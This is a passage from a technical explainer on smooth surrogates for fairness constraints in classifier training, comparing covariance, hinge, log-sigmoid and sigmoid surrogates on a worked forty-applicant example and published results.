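$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}P(f_\theta(x)>0\mid A) = p_A(0)\times E\!\left[\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\Big|\,f_\theta(x)=0,\ A\right].$$

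In a linear model, the second factor is the average value of feature $j$ among the members of A at the threshold. If they average 14 years of schooling and the density is 0.386, raising the weight on schooling by 0.01 raises the group's selection rate by about 0.386 × 14 × 0.01, or 0.054.

Only people at the threshold affect this gradient. An applicant with a score of 7 counts towards the selection rate but not towards its derivative. The gradient of the error rate also depends only on cases at the threshold. This helps to explain why uncertainty sampling, which collects labels for the cases a model is least sure about, in effect carries out gradient descent on the error rate, as *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) shows.

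The population gap is smooth only if the scores are spread smoothly. A model whose features are all categories, such as marital status and type of job, can produce only a limited number of scores, so its population gap is a staircase too. Ghanbari, Li and Scheinberg (2019), in *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers*, point out that the error rate of a linear classifier is also not smooth where all the weights are zero, because everyone then has the same score.

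In a sample, almost nobody has a score of exactly 0, so an estimate of the density there has to use people with nearby scores, and the result depends on the width of the window. Among the forty applicants, nobody has a score within 1 of the threshold, so a window that reaches 1 on either side gives a density of 0 for both groups. A window that reaches 1.5 on either side contains eight people in A and 17 in B. Dividing their shares by the window's width of 3 gives densities of 0.13 and 0.28, so raising the constant appears to narrow the gap at a rate of 0.15 per unit. A window that reaches 10 on either side contains everyone, and the two densities are equal again.

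A narrow window gives a noisy estimate because it contains few people, while a wide one gives a biased estimate because it includes people unlike those at the threshold. Fries explains this trade-off in general. If the window contains 1% of the women in the Adult training data, that is 86 people, and the sampling error is about 11%. A random batch of 256 people from the same data has about 85 women, and on average fewer than one of them is in the window.

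Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, replace each person's score with a narrow bell curve, whose width is called the bandwidth, and calculate selection rates from the sum of the curves. To test the effect of bandwidth, they drew 10,000 values from a normal distribution and estimated the share above the mean. Bandwidths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave 0.5055, 0.5083 and 0.5091, although the estimated density changed a great deal. They conclude that a rough choice of bandwidth is good enough, because the gap depends on the rate rather than the density. But training uses the gradient of the rate, which depends on the density at the threshold. In their test, the sampling error in that density would be about 3% at a bandwidth of 0.1 and 27% at 0.001.

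Ghanbari and colleagues avoid windows by assuming that a linear classifier's scores are roughly normal within each class, since each score is a sum of many features. They can then calculate the error rate and its gradient from the means and covariances of the features. On their test data, this produced classifiers about as accurate as logistic regression, or better, in much less time. The method would work badly for the forty applicants, whose scores are far from normal. Normal curves with the same means and standard deviations give selection rates of 0.19 in A and 0.48 in B, a gap of −0.30 instead of 0.25.

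### Non-convexity and the absolute value

The lack of a gradient is a different problem from non-convexity, though the step function causes both. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, note that the step function makes the demographic parity constraint neither convex nor differentiable. A non-convex function can still be smooth, as the loss of a neural network usually is. Gradient descent often works well on such a function, though training may settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Replacing the step function with a sigmoid restores the gradient but not convexity.

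Taking the absolute value of a gap adds a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. This is a minor problem, because everywhere else the derivative of the absolute gap is the derivative of the signed gap, with its sign reversed if the gap is negative. The kink can make training overshoot, because the penalty is as steep at a gap of 0.001 as at a gap of 0.25.

Cho and colleagues remove the kink with the Huber function, which equals $x^2/2$ when $|x|$ is at most a chosen $\delta$ and continues as a straight line beyond it. In their experiment on synthetic data, they set $\delta$ to 1. Differences between selection rates never exceed 1, so their penalty was half the square of each difference, and its slope shrank with the gap. The decisions must still be smoothed first, because applying the Huber function or squaring to a step function gives another step function.

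### Why the usual remedy works for the loss

A classifier's error rate also changes only in steps. In the example it is 3/40, or 0.075, and it stays there until somebody's score crosses the threshold. *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary* (2022) notes that finding the parameters that make the fewest errors on a dataset is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

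The standard remedy is to minimise a convex function that is never below the error. One example is the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for anyone on the wrong side of the threshold and at least 0 for everyone else. Another is cross-entropy divided by ln 2, which equals 1 at the threshold. For the forty applicants, dividing the average cross-entropy of 0.524 by ln 2 gives an upper bound of 0.76 on the error rate.

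The bound is ten times the actual error rate, but it is still useful because the classifier must be right about everyone if the bound falls below 1/40. In a linear model the average loss is also convex, because it is a sum of convex terms, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor local minimum.

### Why it fails for a difference

A gap subtracts group B's rate from group A's. The function $\max(0, 1+z)$ is a convex upper bound on the step function, and its averages over the forty applicants are 0.95 in A and 1.20 in B, which are upper bounds on the selection rates of 0.40 and 0.15. The difference between these averages is −0.25, while the true gap is 0.25. Replacing A's rate with an upper bound raises the difference and replacing B's lowers it, so the result is not a bound on the gap in either direction. It is not convex either, because subtracting B's convex average adds a concave term.

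A valid convex bound does exist if the two groups use different functions. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, rewrite the gap as

$$\Delta_{DP} = \text{selection rate of A} + \text{rejection rate of B} - 1.$$

Both rates now have a plus sign, so each can have its own convex upper bound. Using $\max(0, 1+z)$ for selections and $\max(0, 1-z)$ for rejections gives a bound of 0.95 + 2.03 − 1 = 1.98, which is valid but uninformative because the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1.

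The more serious problem arises when an engineer limits the absolute gap, which requires also limiting the negative of the gap. The negative equals the rejection rate of A plus the selection rate of B minus 1, and its bound is 4.80 + 1.20 − 1 = 5.00. For any score $z$, the two functions add up to at least 2, so for any model the bounds on the gap and its negative also add up to at least 2, and the larger bound is at least 1. No model can therefore bring both below 0.05, even if its true gap is zero, and making the functions steeper doesn't change this.

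*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) ran into this with straight-line bounds. For scores between $-M$ and $M$, the step function is never above $1 + z/M$, and its negative is never above $-z/M$. Requiring the resulting bounds on the gap, in both directions, to be at most $\Delta$ gives

$$|\text{mean score of A} - \text{mean score of B}| \le M(\Delta - 1).$$

For any tolerance below 1, the right-hand side is negative and no model satisfies the constraint. The paper treats the right-hand side as an adjustable number, $d$. When $d$ is positive, the constraint is convex and easy to satisfy, but it limits the difference in mean scores and no longer guarantees a limit on the gap.

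Zhang and colleagues also keep the problem convex, using a convex function for one direction and a concave function for the other. A single function for both directions would make the problem partly convex and partly concave, and they know only heuristic methods for such problems, which find local optima. They warn that meeting the tolerance on the surrogates does not mean meeting it on the true gap, so they calculate separate limits to relate the surrogates to the true gap.

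## Linear, hinge and other unbounded surrogates

A surrogate gap has the same formula as the true gap, with a function $g$ of the score in place of the step function:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i \in A} g(f_\theta(x_i)) - \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{i \in B} g(f_\theta(x_i)).$$

For the equal opportunity gap, the sums run over qualified people only. The simplest choices of $g$ are linear and hinge functions. They have no upper limit, so a person with a very high score counts for more than one just above the threshold, although the step function counts both as 1. Researchers accept this because some of these functions, combined with a linear model, give a convex training problem, for which a solver can find the best solution.

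### The covariance constraint

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) aims to train classifiers that satisfy the four-fifths rule or a stricter ratio of selection rates. It doesn't constrain the ratio directly, because the ratio is non-convex and changes only when someone crosses the decision threshold. Instead, it limits the covariance (how much two quantities rise and fall together) between a person's group and their signed distance from the decision boundary, where the score is 0. If group membership is only weakly related to which side of the boundary people are on and how far from it they are, the groups' selection rates should be similar.

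For a linear classifier, they use the score as the distance. (The exact distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector.) Let $z_i$ be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, so that its average is $\bar z = N_A/N$. The covariance is the average of $(z_i - \bar z) f_\theta(x_i)$. Each member of A has a factor of $1 - N_A/N = N_B/N$, and each member of B has a factor of $-N_A/N$. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the groups' mean scores, the scores sum to $N_A m_A$ and $N_B m_B$, which gives

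$$\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)f_\theta(x_i) = \frac1N\left(\frac{N_B}{N}N_A m_A - \frac{N_A}{N}N_B m_B\right) = \frac{N_A N_B}{N^2}\,(m_A - m_B).$$

The covariance is therefore a fixed multiple of the difference in mean scores, which is the gap under the linear surrogate, $g(z) = z$. Among the forty applicants, the mean scores are −3.65 in A and −0.13 in B, so the linear surrogate gap is −3.52 and the covariance is a quarter of that, −0.88.

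The multiple that relates covariance to the difference in mean scores affects how strict a covariance limit is. In the training portion of Adult, the multiple is 0.22, so a limit of 0.05 allows the mean scores to differ by 0.23. In Bank Marketing, where Yao and colleagues count 39,210 people in one age group and 1,978 in the other, the multiple is 0.046, so the same limit allows a difference of 1.09.

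Zafar and colleagues minimise the loss while keeping the covariance in the range $[-c, c]$. They also reverse the problem, minimising the size of the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of its lowest value. They designed this second version for the "business necessity" defence in US law, under which an employer may justify some adverse impact but must keep it as small as the job allows. A finer version limits each person's loss separately, so that everyone the original classifier selected is still selected.

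In Zafar and colleagues' experiments on Adult and Bank Marketing, lowering the covariance limit steadily raised the ratio of selection rates, and a covariance of zero gave a ratio of 1 on the training data. To equalise the rates, the classifiers selected fewer men and more women on Adult, but on Bank Marketing they only selected fewer clients from the favoured age group, because this reduced accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between covariance and the ratio only in experiments, and that it depends on the classifier and the data.

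They also state that a classifier with equal selection rates will have a covariance close to zero on a large enough training set. That is true when the two groups have the same distribution of scores, but equal selection rates alone don't guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues give two small datasets as counterexamples. In one, the true gap is 0 and the linear surrogate gap is 0.5. In the other, the true gap is 0.25 and the linear surrogate gap is 0.

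### Matching the mean scores of qualified people

Donini, Oneto and colleagues, in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, apply the linear surrogate to equal opportunity by requiring the average score of qualified people to be about the same in both groups. For a linear model, let $u$ be the average feature vector of qualified people in A minus that of qualified people in B. The difference in mean scores is the dot product of the weight vector and $u$, so the constraint keeps that product close to zero.

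An engineer can make the difference exactly zero by choosing the feature $i$ for which $u$ has its largest entry, replacing every other feature $x_j$ with $x_j - x_i u_j/u_i$, and dropping feature $i$. For example, if qualified people in A average 14 years of schooling and 8 of experience, and those in B average 12 and 4, then $u$ is (2, 4). The only remaining feature is schooling minus half of experience, which averages 10 in both groups, so any linear model of that feature gives qualified people the same mean score in both.

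Donini and colleagues also give a condition under which the linear surrogate is close to the true gap. For the qualified people in each group, they average the decision, coded as +1 or −1, minus the score, and take the absolute value of that average. Half the sum of the two groups' values is an error term, $\hat\Delta$. The absolute equal opportunity gap is at most $\hat\Delta$ plus half the absolute difference in mean scores. This bound is tight when scores are close to +1 or −1, but it is very loose for the forty applicants. Their error term is 2.65 and half the difference in their mean scores is 2.60, so the bound is 5.24 for a true gap of 0.05.

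Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) object in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the condition is itself non-convex, so engineers cannot impose it during training. They can only check it afterwards, when the true gap is just as easy to compute.

### Bent lines

A linear surrogate keeps falling as scores fall, so people whom the classifier rejects with great confidence pull the group's average down. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, prevents this because it is 0 for everyone below the threshold, but it equals the score above the threshold and so is still unbounded there. The hinge $\max(0, 1+z)$ has the same shape, shifted left by 1.

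Zafar and colleagues used such a function in a later paper that compares error rates between groups. As Bendekgey and Sudderth describe it, the constraint is the covariance between group membership and the scores of misclassified people only. An unqualified person is misclassified when the score is positive, so the function for unqualified people is $\max(0, z)$. For qualified people, who are misclassified when the score is negative, it is $\min(0, z)$.

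A hinge surrogate makes the problem non-convex, because subtracting one group's average adds a concave part. Convex-concave solvers replace that part with a linear approximation at the current solution, solve the resulting convex problem and repeat. The result is a local optimum that may be far from the global one.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using a convex function for one direction and a concave function for the other. In their experiments, they applied $\max(0, 1+z)$ and $\min(1, z)$ to the rewritten gap, which is the selection rate of A plus the rejection rate of B, minus 1. They also list similar pairs built from squares and exponentials.

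### Log-sigmoid surrogates

Bendekgey and Sudderth use the function $g(z) = -\log\sigma(-z) = \log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of $\max(0, z)$. It is close to 0 for very negative scores and close to the score for very positive ones. It also equals the cross-entropy loss of an unqualified person, so the penalty and the loss can be combined.

For demographic parity, they apply this function to unqualified people and $\log\sigma(z)$, the negative of a qualified person's loss, to qualified people. The penalised sum is then a cross-entropy loss with a weight for each person, given below, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two groups' shares of the data.

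| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | $1 - \lambda/p_A$ | $1 + \lambda/p_B$ |
| Unqualified | $1 + \lambda/p_A$ | $1 - \lambda/p_B$ |

With the forty applicants and a penalty weight of 0.1, the ten qualified people in A and the sixteen unqualified people in B have a weight of 0.8. The qualified people in B and the unqualified people in A, fourteen in total, have a weight of 1.2. Giving them more weight in training tends to raise B's selection rate and lower A's.

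An older method by Kamiran and Calders also reweights people, but it calculates the weights from the data before training. In group A, the weights are 0.70 for qualified people and 1.30 for unqualified people. In group B, they are 1.75 and 0.81. Bendekgey and Sudderth found that these fixed weights often reduced the gap only slightly. They recommend searching for $\lambda$ during training, since the data alone do not determine how much reweighting a model needs.

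Their other version, the log-sigmoid sum, uses the rewritten gap. It applies $\log(1+e^{z})$ to group A and $\log(1+e^{-z})$ to group B, divides both by ln 2, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. The result is never below the true gap. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they bound the gap in one direction only, after labelling the groups so that the gap starts positive.

The bound guarantees little by itself. If the two groups have identical scores, the true gap is 0 but the bound is at least 1, because the two functions add up to at least 2 at every score. A bound of 0.05 is possible only for a model that strongly favours B. In practice, Bendekgey and Sudderth therefore raise $\lambda$ until the true gap is within the tolerance, instead of setting a limit on the surrogate.

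### Which of these problems are convex

Some of the surrogates give a convex problem, but only when the loss is convex and the score is linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression or a support vector machine, including one with a fixed kernel. None of them does in a neural network, because the score is not linear in the parameters. The table also gives each surrogate's value for the forty applicants, whose true demographic parity gap is 0.25.

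| Surrogate | Value for the forty applicants | Convex with a linear model? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $z$ | −3.52 | yes, as a limit in both directions or as a penalty |
| ReLU difference, $\max(0,z)$ | −0.50 | no |
| Hinge difference, $\max(0,1+z)$ | −0.25 | no |
| Paired hinge bounds | gap between −5.00 and 1.98 | yes, but there may be no solution |
| Log-sigmoid difference | −0.89 | as a penalty, if $\lambda$ is at most the smaller group's share of the data |
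| Log-sigmoid sum | gap at most 1.90 | yes, as a penalty or an upper limit |

The limit on $\lambda$ for the log-sigmoid difference keeps all the weights at or above zero. For the forty applicants, it is 0.5.

### The wrong sign

The classifier selects 40% of A and 15% of B, yet all four differences in the table are negative, as if it favoured B. In the linear surrogate, the twelve rejected people in A, with scores of −7, outweigh the eight selected ones. The hinge is 0 for those twelve, but it is 8 for each of the three selected people in B and only 2.39 for each of the eight selected people in A, so B's total is 24 and A's is 19.1.

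If the engineer requires the linear surrogate gap to be zero, training can meet that requirement by raising the scores of the twelve rejected people in A from −7 to −1.14. All twelve remain below the threshold, so the true gap is still 0.25.

A signed penalty can work better. If the measured true gap favors A, adding $\lambda$ times the surrogate gap to the loss pushes A's scores down relative to B's, even though the surrogate gap is already negative. Bendekgey and Sudderth point out that the surrogate gap may have to fall well below zero before the true gap is small enough.

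### The missing intercept

Adding the same number to every score shifts both groups' means equally, so the linear surrogate does not depend on the model's intercept, although the true gap does. Lowering all forty scores by 1.4 changes the true gap from 0.25 to −0.15, and raising them by 1.4 instead changes it to −0.60, while the linear surrogate gap stays at −3.52.

Lohaus and colleagues prove this for the constraints of both Zafar and colleagues and Donini and colleagues. To illustrate it, they trained a linear classifier under the constraint and then shifted it sideways, which changed the true gap but not the surrogate. Among the classifiers that satisfy the constraint, only the prediction loss determines the intercept, and the loss does not account for the gap.

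*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* arrives at the same constraint and treats its lack of a threshold as an advantage, because the paper aims for a classifier that is fair at every threshold. But equal mean scores do not ensure equal selection rates at any threshold, and the paper calls the constraint "fairly weak" and adds another that compares the variances of the two groups' scores.

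### Flexible models

The linear surrogate has less effect on models that can adjust individual scores. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores people by their similarity to training examples and so allows a very irregular boundary. With only a weak penalty on complexity (regularisation), changing the fairness tolerance did not change the true gap. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people's scores a long way, which changes the mean a great deal but alters few decisions.

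Their results on CelebA show how much the two quantities can differ. The task was to predict smiling from 38 other annotated traits, and the table gives average absolute values for demographic parity on test data. Their own method, SearchFair, searches for a penalty weight that brings the true gap to zero.

| Method and kernel | Linear surrogate gap | True gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, linear | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
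| Covariance constraint, linear | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| SearchFair, linear | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| No constraint, RBF | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Covariance constraint, RBF | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| SearchFair, RBF | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The covariance constraint removed about 96% of the surrogate gap but only about 15% of the true gap. The classifiers with almost no true gap had large surrogate gaps, so a limit on the surrogate would have ruled them out. The linear kernel did no better than the RBF kernel here, so a simple model does not guarantee that the constraint will work.

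### When the paired bounds have no solution

For any model, the hinge bounds on the gap and on its negative add up to at least 2, so no model can keep both below a small tolerance. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and calculated looser limits on the surrogates that still guarantee the true gap stays within the tolerance. These limits depend on $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$, the most negative and most positive gaps any classifier could have on the data.

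For the hinge pair, their formulas simplify. To guarantee a true gap between $-c$ and $c$, the bound on the gap must be at most $c + 1 + G_{\min}$, and the bound on its negative must be at most $c + 1 - G_{\max}$. Since the two bounds always add up to at least 2, a solution requires

$$2c \ge G_{\max} - G_{\min}.$$

Zhang and colleagues report extremes of ±0.967 for Adult, where the other features almost reveal a person's sex. The smallest tolerance the method can guarantee there is therefore 0.967, which every classifier already meets. On a Dutch census dataset, the extremes are ±0.516, and every classifier again meets the smallest tolerance the method can guarantee.

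Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem on a synthetic dataset, where the constraints had no solution for any tolerance up to 1.13, although a gap cannot exceed 1. By adjusting the limits, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless obtained much smaller gaps on Adult and the Dutch data than the covariance constraint did. A two-sided guarantee cannot explain this result.

### Penalties without a minimum

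An unbounded surrogate can also make the training objective meaningless. When the penalty is signed, training can keep lowering the penalised sum by making the surrogate gap more negative, as long as the penalty falls faster than the prediction loss rises.

Suppose the twelve rejected applicants in A, and nobody else, share a feature, such as having no driving licence. Lowering the weight on that feature by 1 lowers their scores by 1. Two of the twelve are qualified, and each one's loss rises by almost 1, so the average loss over forty people rises by almost 2/40, or 0.05. The loss of the ten unqualified people hardly changes. A's mean score falls by 12/20, so a linear penalty falls by 0.6λ. If λ is above 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, the penalty falls faster than the loss rises however low the weight goes, so the objective has no minimum. The true gap does not improve, because the classifier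 had already rejected all twelve.

Bendekgey and Sudderth prove the general result. For a feature $j$ that is never negative and has a higher average in A than in B, the critical penalty weight under the linear surrogate is

$$\lambda_j^* = \frac{p_1\,\mu_{j1}}{\mu_{jA}-\mu_{jB}},$$

where $p_1$ is the share of people who are qualified, $\mu_{j1}$ is the feature's average among them, and $\mu_{jA}$ and $\mu_{jB}$ are its averages in the two groups. Above $\lambda_j^*$, the objective falls without limit as the feature's weight goes to minus infinity. If B has the higher average, the weight goes to plus infinity instead, and unqualified people replace qualified ones in the numerator. The smallest critical value among all the features applies to the whole model.

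On Adult, the feature that marks work in protective services, such as policing, gives a critical value of about 0.066. Above it, the model's average log-likelihood (the negative of its loss) was far lower. Accuracy barely reflected this because only 4% of people have the feature, so an engineer who tracks only accuracy and the gap could miss the problem.

A two-sided limit on the covariance avoids this problem by stopping the surrogate gap from going far below zero. Regularisation also keeps the weights finite, but they can still grow large enough to damage predictions. Neural networks are more vulnerable to this problem because they learn their own features and can create one with a very low critical value. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a network on the CelebA photographs, the linear penalty failed almost immediately.

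The shape of the surrogate determines which of these failures can happen. The ReLU and log-sigmoid functions are flat for very negative scores, so training gains nothing by pushing those scores lower. They rise without limit on the other side, however, and the ReLU difference failed on COMPAS. Bendekgey and Sudderth prove that for a flat-left surrogate and the version of equal opportunity that compares unqualified people, the critical value is at least the fraction of the data made up of unqualified members of B, divided by the surrogate's slope at very high scores. The log-sigmoid difference never failed in their experiments. The log-sigmoid sum cannot fail this way because both of its averages are positive, but it gave lower likelihoods, which they suspect is because it penalises confident predictions.

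Smoothness also helps. In Bendekgey and Sudderth's experiments on tabular data, training with the hinge and ReLU functions took about ten times as long to converge as training with their log-sigmoid counterparts.

### Outliers and large scores

A single person can have a large effect on a mean. If one of the selected people in B had a score of 1,000 instead of 7, the linear surrogate gap would move from −3.52 to −53.17, although no decision would change.

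Bendekgey and Sudderth tested the effect on training on a synthetic dataset with two features, whose values were mostly between 0 and 15. Ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.89 and a demographic parity gap of 0.33. With penalty weights chosen to bring the gap down to 0.03, the linear surrogate and the log-sigmoid sum both had an accuracy of 0.74. The researchers then added one qualified member of group B with a value of 1,000 for both features. The ordinary and log-sigmoid models did not change, because both already classified the new person correctly. The linear model's accuracy fell to 0.53 at the same gap.

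The outlier did its damage through the penalty's gradient. For a linear model, the derivative of the linear surrogate with respect to a weight is the difference between the groups' averages for that feature, and the outlier dominated B's averages. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by raising that one person's score, whatever happened to everyone else's. Placing the same outlier in group A did no harm.

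Real data contain milder cases. Yao and colleagues trained logistic regression models and counted the people whose scores were outliers on a box plot. They made up 7.61% of Adult, 5.12% of COMPAS and 0.82% of Bank Marketing, and the classifiers selected almost all of them. Yao and colleagues argue that such outliers increase the surrogate error and make the surrogate gap vary more from sample to sample. A function that stays between 0 and 1 limits this variance because it keeps the surrogate gap between −1 and 1, whereas a linear or hinge function has no such limit.

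### When linear surrogates still do well

The linear surrogate works when the difference in mean scores is a good summary of how the groups' scores differ. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, equal means imply equal selection rates at every threshold. The two large groups in the earlier example, with selection rates of 0.40 and 0.15 and standard deviations of 1, have a linear surrogate gap of 0.78. This is about three times the true gap but has the right sign, and closing it closes the true gap. If the standard deviations differ, the selection rates can differ even when the means are equal. With a mean of −1 in both groups and standard deviations of 1 in A and 2 in B, the linear surrogate gap is 0, but the selection rates are 0.16 and 0.31.

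These surrogates work best with linear models that have many features of ordinary size, because each score is a sum of many small contributions and no weight can change the scores of only a few people. Zafar and colleagues got their good results with models of this type, and Lohaus and colleagues also found reasonable gaps on Adult and the Dutch data with a linear kernel. The gaps were usually larger with an RBF kernel. The result on Adult is weaker evidence than it looks, because every method that reached a very small demographic parity gap there used a classifier close to one that gives everybody the same answer.

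Donini and colleagues report better results than competing methods on four of five datasets, and their error term $\hat\Delta$ was small in those experiments. But among the model settings whose accuracy was at least 90% of the best, they chose the one with the smallest equal opportunity gap. Lohaus and colleagues found that this kind of selection tends to reduce the gap for the methods they compared, and they argue that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the selection is responsible for the reduction.

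## Sigmoids and other bounded surrogates

Unbounded surrogates go wrong mainly because of people whose scores lie far from the threshold. A bounded surrogate rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, so nobody can count for more than one selected person. Raising one selected applicant's score in group B from 7 to 1,000 moved the linear surrogate gap by about 50, but it moves a sigmoid surrogate gap by only 0.00005.

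Because a bounded surrogate gap lies between −1 and 1, a signed penalty can lower the training objective by at most λ. In Bendekgey and Sudderth's analysis, runaway weights occur only if the surrogate still has a slope at very high or very low scores, and the sigmoid flattens at both ends.

### Averaging the predicted probabilities

The simplest bounded surrogate is the sigmoid, $g(z) = \sigma(z)$. A group's surrogate selection rate is then its average predicted probability. Among the forty applicants, the average in A is (8 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.001)/20, or 0.32. In B it is (3 × 0.999 + 17 × 0.2)/20, which is also 0.32. The true gap is 0.25, but the surrogate gap is about 0, so a penalty on the absolute value of the surrogate gap is already near zero.

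The two averages agree because B's 17 rejected people each add 0.2 to B's total, or 3.4 altogether, while A's eight selected people each add only 0.8 to A's. For the equal opportunity gap, the averages among qualified people are 0.64 in A and 0.80 in B, so the surrogate gap is −0.16, while the true gap is 0.05. Reducing the size of the surrogate gap means raising the scores of A's qualified people relative to B's, although A already has the higher true positive rate.

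A model is calibrated within a group if its probabilities match the outcomes there, so that, for example, a fifth of the people given a probability of 0.2 are qualified. The group's average probability then equals its base rate, whereas its selection rate depends on the threshold. For a model that is calibrated in both groups, the surrogate gap, which is the difference in average probabilities, therefore equals the difference in base rates, about 0.20 for men and women in the Adult training data. Closing this gap when base rates differ makes the model miscalibrated for at least one group.

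An engineer who uses the plain sigmoid for equal opportunity is instead enforcing equal average probabilities for qualified people in each group. Yao and colleagues list this as a separate fairness standard, "balance for positive class".

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that, for any small number η, there are smooth score distributions for which the gap in average probabilities differs from the gap in decisions by at least 1 − η. Suppose everyone in one group has a probability close to 0.51 and everyone in the other close to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects the whole first group and nobody in the second, so the gap in decisions is 1, but the average probabilities differ by only about 0.02.

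Multiplying the surrogate by 50 would correct this case but make others worse. If the probabilities are close to 0.99 in one group and 0.51 in the other, the classifier selects everyone and the true gap is 0, but the average probabilities differ by 0.48, and multiplying by 50 gives 24. No constant rescaling works for both cases. These cases are extreme, and the probabilities of real groups usually overlap, so the proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how large the error usually is.

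The same paper also tests the effect on training, using subgroups that combine several attributes, such as race, sex and age, and comparing each with everyone else. Its method replaces each probability $p$ with $\sigma((p - \tfrac12)/\tau)$, which is steeper for a smaller width $\tau$, and one experiment omits this step. The test on Adult used 4,522 training examples and 228 subgroups, with an average of 20 people each, about five of them qualified. The measure of unfairness was the part of each subgroup's equal opportunity gap that sampling error could not explain.

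Reducing the average of that measure to 0.001 left the plain-probability version with a cross-entropy loss of about 0.57 on Adult, compared with 0.43 for the steeper version. Predicting the overall base rate for everyone in Adult gives a loss of about 0.56, so the plain version did no better than a constant prediction. On COMPAS, the two versions' losses differed by only 0.01 to 0.02. On the German credit data, which had 500 training examples, the plain version's gradient was so small that the model never moved away from the one trained without a penalty.

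### Steeper curves

Yao and colleagues steepen the sigmoid with a slope $w$, which gives $g(z) = \sigma(wz)$. As $w$ grows, the curve approaches the step function at every score except 0, where it stays at one half. For the forty applicants, a slope of 5 gives surrogate selection rates of 0.400 and 0.151, a gap of 0.249.

Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, use the surrogate $\tanh(c\max(0, z))$ with $c = 3$, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The surrogate is 0 for rejected people. For selected people it equals $2\sigma(6z) - 1$, which rises quickly from 0 towards 1 as $z$ increases. Using 600 artificial people with two features, they compared the true and surrogate demographic parity gaps over a range of straight-line boundaries. The gaps from their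 surrogate matched the pattern of the true gaps much more closely than those from the linear surrogate or $\min(0, z)$ did.

The ramp, which Yao and colleagues credit to Goh and colleagues (2016) among others, is a straight line with its ends cut off: $g(z) = \min(\max(0, z + \tfrac12), 1)$. It has a corner at each end. Khatti and colleagues round the corners by writing the ramp as two nested maxima and replacing each $\max(0, t)$ with $\tfrac12(t + \sqrt{t^2+\mu})$, where $\mu$ is a small positive number. The result is their smoothed step:

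$$b = \tfrac12\Bigl(z+\tfrac12+\sqrt{(z+\tfrac12)^2+\mu}\Bigr), \qquad g(z) = 1-\tfrac12\Bigl(1-b+\sqrt{(1-b)^2+\mu}\Bigr).$$

For very low scores it settles slightly below 0, at about −μ/4, which makes no practical difference when μ is small.

The kernel density method of Cho and colleagues also gives a bounded surrogate. The share of each person's bell curve above the threshold is $g(z) = \Phi(z/h)$, where $h$ is the bandwidth and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

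The table applies these functions to the forty applicants. The last column gives the derivative of $g$ at a score of ln 4, the score of the eight selected people in A. It measures how strongly the surrogate changes with a small change in one of those scores.

| Surrogate | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Derivative at ln 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step function (true gap) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
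| Sigmoid, slope 1 | 0.001 | −0.159 | 0.160 |
| Sigmoid, slope 2 | 0.176 | −0.012 | 0.111 |
| Sigmoid, slope 5 | 0.249 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| Tanh, c = 3 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Ramp | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Smoothed step, μ = 0.01 | 0.247 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| Normal curve, h = 1 | 0.146 | −0.037 | 0.153 |

The surrogates that come close to the true gaps have derivatives near zero. No one's score is within one half of the threshold, so the ramp gives both gaps exactly but has zero gradient, which makes it as useless for training here as the step function.

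The tanh surrogate is flat below the threshold, so rejected people contribute nothing to its gradient. The penalty can lower the scores of selected people in A, but it cannot directly raise the scores of rejected people in B, whose scores it changes only through parameters they share with people the classifier selects. If the model rejects everybody, the surrogate gap and its gradient are both 0. Padh and colleagues add a small multiple of the cross-entropy loss to their fairness objective to keep training away from such constant solutions.

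### Smoothing the scores

All these functions do the same thing to the scores, and the sigmoid is the easiest case. Suppose a random number $\varepsilon$ comes from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, and has a scale of $1/w$. Then

$$\sigma(wz) = P(z + \varepsilon > 0).$$

A surrogate selection rate is thus the classifier's average selection rate if independent noise were added to every score before applying the threshold. At slope 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.81, and a rejected person in B with a score of −1.386 crosses the threshold one time in five. At slope 5 the standard deviation is 0.36, and the same person crosses it about one time in a thousand.

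In terms of the whole distribution, the surrogate replaces each person's score $f_i$ with a small hill, called a kernel, and adds the hills up:

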